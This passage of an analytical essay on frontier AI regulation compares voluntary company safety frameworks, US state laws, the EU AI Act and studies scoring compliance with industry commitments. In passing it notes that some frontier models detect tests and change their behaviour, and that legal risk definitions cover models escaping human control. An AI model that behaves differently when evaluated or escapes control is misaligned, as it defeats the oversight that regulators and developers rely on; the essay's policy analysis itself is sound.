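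One reply is that voluntary promises already bind companies more than critics admit. The Center for AI Safety wrote that companies could break them without serious repercussions, but a reader who had worked on voluntary schemes in other industries disagreed. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established procedures. These pressures are real, but they mostly apply to a promise that a company visibly breaks, and much less to one that it amends with notice or to a generous reading of nine out of twenty.

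### Whether there will be another chance

Much of the disagreement about timing is about how many chances legislators will get. A commenter on Campos's post agreed that the frameworks were insufficient but said this was beside the point. He expected repeated opportunities to legislate as AI grew more important to the economy, so modest early rules would make better ones easier to pass. But Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before governments had time to improve a weak first law.

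The commenter has been partly right so far. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, and Wheeler's *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) counts more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. But Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, and Congress has not passed even a transparency law for frontier models. Legislators have had repeated chances to act and have mostly just required disclosure. This makes the demand for binding rules now more reasonable than it was in 2023, although Wheeler warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know.

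### Regulators know less than companies

Regulators can't easily judge frontier AI development because details of training data, training methods and safety tests are often trade secrets, and some of the relevant knowledge is unwritten and held only by the people who do the work. Thomas adds that even if a government obtained the details, its rules on hiring and pay would make it hard to employ people who could interpret them. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well.

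A law can require companies to hand over information, which a voluntary scheme can't. Some of the expertise needed for independent verification also exists outside the companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepts that most of it is inside them, but names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big auditors as organisations that already have much of what verification would need. It says what is missing is a system that requires and rewards their work.

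Legislators can also put the burden of proof on the company. The regulator would then need less knowledge, because it would judge the company's case for safety instead of building its own case for danger. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in roughly this way, and Rost reports that by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 that use AI. However, most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI.

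Frontier models are harder to test because some of them detect tests and change their behaviour, and full access to a model's weights doesn't solve that. The company's own scientists face the same difficulty, so it's a weak reason to prefer their verdict. But it is a problem for some supporters of binding rules. Wasil rejects safety frameworks partly because they rely on tests that don't exist, yet the licensing agency he favours as a second option would require companies to show that their systems are sufficiently safe. Without reliable tests, the agency would have to refuse nearly every licence or grant licences on weak evidence, and supporters should say which they want.

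### Rules that suit the incumbents

The most popular objection comes from people who want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei probably means what he writes. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and that the proposed law would require everyone to conduct the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather have agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

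In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez uses the word "cartel" and recalls that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as official credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez has an interest in the matter, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and disputes only who should write them.

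On the right, Erick Erickson's *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

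Thomas replies that every system faces this danger, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. He also doubts that compliance costs would keep newcomers out, since anyone training a frontier model already spends billions on computing. That answers the worry about cost, but a rule can favour incumbents in other ways. A law requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would suit a company that runs its models on its own servers, but could shut out one that lets customers download them, however much that company was willing to spend.

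The aviation example is also more encouraging than Erickson suggests. The Civil Aeronautics Board mainly decided which routes airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. When Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, it removed those controls but kept the safety rules. Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies that aircraft are safe. He also supports a collective agreement on how fast AI companies may advance, which is closer to what the board did and deserves more suspicion.

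Regulatory capture moves the same conflict of interest from the company to the agency. That risk is a good reason to keep companies from drafting the law, to publish the criteria for approving auditors, and to give smaller rivals a say. It does not seem to be a reason to prefer voluntary rules, since companies already control those themselves.

### Developers outside the law's reach

If an American law makes American companies wait, Chinese companies may not wait with them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes much of the talk about an AI race but still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. This objection applies particularly to the collective-action argument, because Company B in Wasil's example may be in another country, and a law that binds only Company A could leave A worse off.

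Competition with China is a much weaker objection to the conflict-of-interest argument. Competition does not make an American company a better judge of its own test results, and an independent review of those results need not take longer than the company's own.

The strength of the objection also depends on how much delay the law would cause. If a country's developers lead by several months, a three-week audit would use up little of that lead, but a two-year pause would use up all of it. Bauschard adds that people who invoke the race rarely say which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much, or for how long. Without those answers, no one can say how strict a national law can safely be.

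National laws can reach some foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells there, although they're harder to apply to a model that anyone can download. The Center for AI Safety proposes legal duties for chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, because every frontier developer needs large amounts of computing power and relatively few companies supply it. Governments can also agree on common rules. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the G7 discussions in June 2026, Gomez said leaders and AI executives had largely agreed that democracies need to coordinate their standards. This coordination would leave out China, and Amodei wants a separate bilateral arrangement with it. Until there is an arrangement with China, the collective-action argument supports national rules that cause modest delays much better than it supports a long national pause.

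## Proposals that combine company frameworks with law

Co-regulation can make a company's safety framework binding while letting the company write it. Three American states have adopted this approach since 2025, and the European Union uses a stricter version.

Suppose a company's framework promises a trial with novices before every major release, and the company skips one to meet a launch date. If the framework is voluntary, the company risks bad press and unhappy staff. Under the state laws, the attorney general can sue. But if the company had never promised the trial, the attorney general would have no case, because the laws only require the framework to cover testing in some way. How easily companies can change their promises also matters a great deal.

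### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also have a framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally.

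These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects safety staff who report dangers and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

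The definition of a reportable incident covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most dangerous model and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would have no duty under this provision to tell California.

New York legislators first passed a tougher version of their law, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and aligned the definition of a large developer with California's. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes beyond California's SB 53 in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department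 of Financial Services, funded by large developers, can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements.

Illinois became the third state in July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its main addition, an annual audit by an independent third party. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, how it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. (Whether this is enough to make an auditor independent is a separate question.)

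The auditor checks compliance, including compliance with the company's own framework. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. A company could set its biological weapons threshold far too high, follow the rest of its framework and pass the audit.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

EU legislators put the basic safety duties in the law itself. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies must also test models with "systemic risk", assess and mitigate those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so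 it probably covers some of the 2026 Claude models that fall below 10^26.

Company-written frameworks are part of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write a framework covering at least four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must define levels of risk, decide which it would accept, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

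The drafters also tried to discourage narrow readings of the Code. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the text calls for "purposive interpretation", meaning that each commitment should be read in light of its purpose. A signatory would have a weak defence if it met the wording of a testing commitment with a test it knew to be uninformative.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
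|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; main safety duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; register with the state | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and an annual outside audit | Test models, mitigate systemic risks, secure models, keep documentation |
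| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
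| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 for duties; August 2026 for fines |
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but the Act's own duties still apply |

The dates and fines for Illinois come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum European fine for a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

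### Weakening a framework lawfully

The three states have nearly identical clauses requiring a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company doesn't need anyone's approval, and the statutes set no standard for the justification beyond the general ban on misleading statements. They also don't require the company to wait before relying on the new version, so it could apparently raise a threshold, release a model under it the next day and publish the justification three weeks later.

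These laws are therefore much better at preventing a company from quietly breaking its promises than from openly lowering them. They still have some value in the second case, because the public gets a dated record of each change, and a company that says it loosened a safeguard because of new evidence can get into legal trouble if there was no such evidence.

One drawback is that the laws make precise promises riskier. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to run a particular trial with two hundred people, but it can hardly violate a framework that says it "may" run trials. Over time, lawyers may remove the specific commitments that made the voluntary frameworks useful. New York's law requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. California's law lacks those two words, so New York has somewhat stronger grounds for challenging vague descriptions.

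Companies can loosen their frameworks in Europe too. Under the Code, a signatory must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days. But its legal duty to mitigate systemic risks stays the same. If the Commission thinks the new version leaves a serious risk unaddressed, it can demand further measures, restrict the model or impose a fine. This legal minimum depends on the Commission deciding what mitigation is adequate, a judgement that supporters of company-written rules think regulators are badly placed to make.

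Legislators could tighten the American laws without giving up much flexibility. They could let companies strengthen a framework immediately but delay any loosening until, say, 60 days after the change is published. Companies would still write the rules, but they couldn't weaken one as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious division of work in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide which outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

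A private regulator is attractive because it can pay AI researchers what they earn elsewhere and revise its methods without a vote. It could also reject a framework as inadequate, which Illinois's auditors are not required to do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is similar in that licensed organisations would judge each developer's framework.

The danger is that AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That could work well for self-driving cars, because officials would see within months if cars under one regulator crashed twice as often per mile as cars under another. It would work less well for engineered pandemics, because there would probably be none for years under either a terrible regulator or an excellent one. The government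 would need another measure, such as retesting a sample of the models each regulator had approved, and for that it would need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

I think this makes regulatory markets a better fit for frequent, smaller harms than for the rare disasters that the frameworks mostly cover.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require developers to insure themselves against the harm their models cause. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards, charge careless companies more and refuse the worst. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil recommends compulsory insurance and punitive damages in smaller cases where a company came close to causing a catastrophe.

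Mandatory insurance is meant to address companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, but the cover needed to deter a risky release can be very large. In the earlier example, a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster was still worth $500 million to the company after subtracting its own expected loss. If the law required $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $50 million, and the company would pay it and go ahead. The premium would cancel the gain only if the required cover reached $500 billion, a thousand times the size of the policies that private insurers offer American nuclear plants.

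An insurer that covers the first $50 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $60 billion or $10 trillion. Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, which hardly exist here. Insurance seems more useful for harms such as cyberattacks, where claims will accumulate and an insurer's conditions might improve security generally. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address the larger risks through cases small enough for a company to pay.

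### Agreements among companies

If no company wants to hold back alone, the simplest remedy would be for the leading companies to agree to hold back together. In the United States, this could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to delay their products looks a lot like a cartel restricting output, even if its purpose is safety. Companies that violate the Act can face criminal charges, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

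A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. An AI company would be making nearly the same argument if it claimed that competition makes models unsafe.

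Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, particularly if companies remain free to sell what they like. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. The same week, Elon Musk suggested that the American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models. A common test is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement not to release models that fail it is harder. Mutual testing would also show each company what its rivals are about to sell.

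Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a proposed safety agreement, but its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. A statute would protect them much better. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the same duty on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Companies may lobby together for such a law without breaching antitrust rules. A company that says antitrust law prevents it from slowing down therefore has a good reason to support legislation.

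### What the companies asked for by late 2026

In July 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all wanted independent tests before release and a single American body to set standards. Their proposals agree less on the details, especially on whether anyone could stop a release.

Anthropic's June proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would give the government the most power, including a new agency that could block releases. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' policy documents, notes that the proposal would also assign assessors to companies at random and require companies to report stolen weights within 15 days, which would close the gap in SB 53.

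On 30 November Amodei went further with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
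- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block internal use matters because a company can gain a great deal from a model, or lose control of it, before any customer sees it. The last two principles go well beyond enforcing company frameworks, since the government would set the pace of research. Anthropic has started observing its own waiting period, but Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters, that it lasts 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

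OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, become the main federal institution for frontier safety. An analyst who annotated OpenAI's full proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found two weaknesses. First, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block one, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Second, a government could weaken the system by cutting CAISI's staff, without changing the law. The analyst added that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than the private ones OpenAI had in mind.

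The other part of OpenAI's plan is "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's chief of global affairs, argues that states are aligning on similar safeguards that can become a national standard. The wording of the three state laws supports this description. OpenAI wants every state law to require a public framework, incident reporting and independent audits. So far, only Illinois requires all three.

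Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. According to Pielemeier and colleagues' summary of Google's plan, developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model, and the government would have no general power to block the release. Established audit firms would audit developers annually, at first checking mainly whether each company had followed its own process. The arrangement therefore resembles the Illinois law more than the regulation of stockbrokers.

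In its main statement, from 2023, Microsoft called for a regulator to license powerful models before deployment, as well as the data centres that train them. It also wanted developers to give notice of large training runs. This is stricter than most later proposals, and it is unclear how much of it Microsoft would support today.

Meta rejects review before release. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future Is for Everyone* that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials might learn about dangers earlier than under the other plans, but they would have no formal way to act on them. The document doesn't mention outside audits.

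Of the five, only Anthropic and Microsoft have clearly asked for the government to have the power to refuse permission. OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position since June. In September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves, and that companies must also be required to fix the problems evaluators find.

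### Congress and the state laws

Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Stanton reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both chambers from January and plan to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

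Opponents of state regulation have tried to override state AI laws without offering much to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards. Illinois followed with votes of 52 to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

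Most of the companies would prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, but they differ on what should replace the state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards in its own proposal. The California and New York laws already allow for a limited change, letting a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. If a federal law overrode the rest of the state laws and offered only a test by CAISI, which could not block a release, it would add an outside check before release. But it would remove the duty to follow a published framework, unless Congress included that duty in the new law.

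## Whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on whether their public documents showed them keeping the eight promises. The signatories were the original fifteen companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 53 per cent.

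Other groups have graded the companies' safety frameworks and tracked who published one by the Seoul deadline. Nearly all of this work relies on what companies choose to reveal, which limits what it can show about their behaviour.

### How the White House scores work

The White House text doesn't specify what counts as keeping a promise. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording. A company earns a point if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what the indicator describes. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis don't count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

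Anthropic's score for protecting its model weights shows how this works. The commitment has three indicators:

- **Does the company secure its weights?** Anthropic had written that it was introducing two-party controls, which require a second person to approve sensitive actions, along with other security practices. It got the point.
- **Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats?** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one, so it got this point too.
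- **Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their work?** The policy discussed tools for managing access, but didn't specify that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic got no point.

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three (67 per cent), tying with OpenAI and Microsoft for the best result. Nobody checked whether its insider-threat programme was effective, and the company may have lost the third point more because of a loosely worded sentence than because of lax access controls.

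The average for weight security was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, because one table credits Palantir with all three points while the text lists it among the eleven. Some of the zeros mean little, since several signatories hardly develop models. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. But at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably have revealed more.

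### Which companies scored well

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed that September, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent.

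These two patterns largely overlap, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored only 37 per cent, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself. Forum membership directly helped with two of the 30 indicators, because Wang and colleagues largely relied on it as evidence that a company shares non-public information about risks. Those two indicators could account for less than 7 percentage points of the gap, which was about 34. Much of the rest may reflect that these six companies build large models and have staff to document them. The commitments fit a business software company like Salesforce less well.

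### How strong the promises are

A company can score well on the White House commitments without having promised much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead grades twelve frameworks on the strength of their promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the grading for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

The study used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A company's safety framework gets a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, where 0 means it doesn't mention the practice. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider".

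Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. However, they also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Most companies could therefore have made much firmer promises by adopting commitments that others had already published.

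The graders were not entirely detached. Campos, whose objections to the first frameworks are described earlier, co-wrote the paper, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses SaferAI's help and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader but harder to check. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover frameworks as well as areas such as current harms and information sharing. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only the averages. The grades reflect the reviewers' own standards, including in areas where a company may have promised nothing.

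| | White House commitments, public evidence to end of 2024 | Strength of framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

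Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures, but the ranking of the other companies depends on what the graders assessed. Google scored 77 per cent for documenting what it had done about some loosely worded pledges, and 20 per cent for how firmly its framework binds it. These scores don't conflict, and a company can even improve its record of keeping promises by making weaker ones, because it then has fewer definite promises to break.

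### Who met the Seoul deadline

The easiest promise to check is the Seoul signatories' pledge to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 February 2025. Only four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had.

Four of the sixteen original signatories had published nothing that METR counted: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two others had published less than the pledge required. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Among the companies that signed later, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not. The British government had added the later signatories to its list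 only days before the deadline, so missing it is weaker evidence about whether those two keep their promises.

The Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, also graded what the sixteen had published. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic. Ten of the sixteen had not fully met the pledge, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. The Midas Project's announcement includes no response from the companies.

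The companies that missed the deadline have been slow to catch up. Stelling and colleagues list the same six as still without frameworks. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one.

Even so, companies' response to the deadline is the best evidence that an unenforced promise can change what they do. The number of frameworks tripled in about six months, and companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The European Union was drafting its Code of Practice at the time, which gave companies another reason to write a framework. But so many companies published close to the summit that the promise very probably mattered. The promise had a fixed date, and anyone could see whether a company had published something, although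 it was much harder to agree on whether the document was any good.

### Promises that companies appear to have broken

The clearest breach of a company's own framework was xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues record the breach but give no explanation from xAI.

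xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to letting outsiders test its safeguards and, in some cases, to notifying law enforcement immediately. In August 2025 xAI published a new version that changed both to things it "may" do. The new version also removed specific capability thresholds, after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI could fairly reply that it had labelled the February version a draft, but a reader who relied on that draft would have had the wrong idea of what xAI would do a few months later.

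The revisions may also have broken a promise by the Seoul signatories, who are free to change their approach but undertook to make their reasons public. Stelling and colleagues found that new versions from both xAI and Google DeepMind weakened commitments without clear justification. Google DeepMind, for example, had named three internal councils with a role in its decisions, but the new version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". When Anthropic dropped its much more important promise to pause, in 2026, it explained itself at length, so it seems to have kept the Seoul promise to give reasons.

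Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and these can depend on how a promise is interpreted. Meta says it met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, since a separate commitment covered public reporting. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, but got no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

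Meta's reading has some basis in the original text, which asks companies to "work toward" sharing information. Nobody has the authority to decide how much work is enough. A court or regulator enforcing the promise would have to settle such questions, but under a voluntary scheme a company and its critics can both keep claiming to be right.

### Disclosure and conduct

Almost all these scores measure what a company discloses, and its conduct may be better or worse. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it tells the public nothing about it, and a company that describes a good testing programme but skips the tests may get full marks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's conduct matches its disclosures.

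The AI Safety Index also depends partly on disclosure. Its survey lets companies describe practices they haven't made public, such as whistleblower protections, so a company that declines to answer gives reviewers less evidence that could raise its grade.

The White House commitment on public reporting is an exception. The companies promised to publish documents, so a missing document breaks the promise. The average for that commitment was 64 per cent.

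Another problem is that vague promises are easy to satisfy. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt where the White House had been unclear, and a stricter reading might have lowered the average of 53 per cent considerably.

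The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. No study compares signatories with similar companies that made no pledge, or scores the same companies before and after signing. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence dating back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Adobe got a point for its Content Authenticity Initiative, which the White House pledge can't have caused because Adobe launched it in 2019.

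The AI Safety Index includes some companies that never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed and scored 0.88 on the index's scale, where a C is worth 2, while Alibaba didn't sign and scored 0.87. Mistral signed and came last, below Alibaba and DeepSeek, another non-signatory. The non-signatories are a poor comparison group because there are so few of them, and DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. But the scores show that a signature alone is a bad guide to a company's safety practices.

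### Do companies comply only where it is cheap?

Sceptics often suggest that companies keep unenforced promises when doing so requires little of them or helps their business. The White House scores allow a rough test of this idea. It is best to compare scores within a single commitment, where differences in wording and secrecy matter less.

The results for public reporting fit the idea well. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the product. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five reported results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same applies to sharing information, since all sixteen had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government body access to their models for testing.

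Companies scored highest, at 92 per cent, on marking AI-generated images and audio. That figure is inflated because half of them don't make models that generate images or audio and passed automatically. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent, more than for any other commitment. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition that develops the industry's standard for labelling content, so they had largely promised to do something they were already working on. When MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories in 2024 about their progress, it also found more evidence of work on watermarking and model testing than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

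The scores for weight security fit the idea less well. They were the lowest of all, even though a frontier developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights. Secrecy may explain this, since a company can guard its weights carefully and reveal little about how. The frameworks offer some support for that explanation. A company that copied its rivals' best passages on security would score 74 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if it did the same for safeguards against misuse.

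Half the companies scored zero on bug bounties, although paying for reports of flaws is cheap and useful. Secrecy can't explain those scores, because bounties work only if people know about them. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have cost little and brought good publicity.

Nobody has measured what each promise costs to keep, so it is also too easy to fit the idea to the results afterwards. A fairer test would have people who hadn't seen the scores rank the 30 indicators by cost, and then check whether companies scored lower on the expensive ones.

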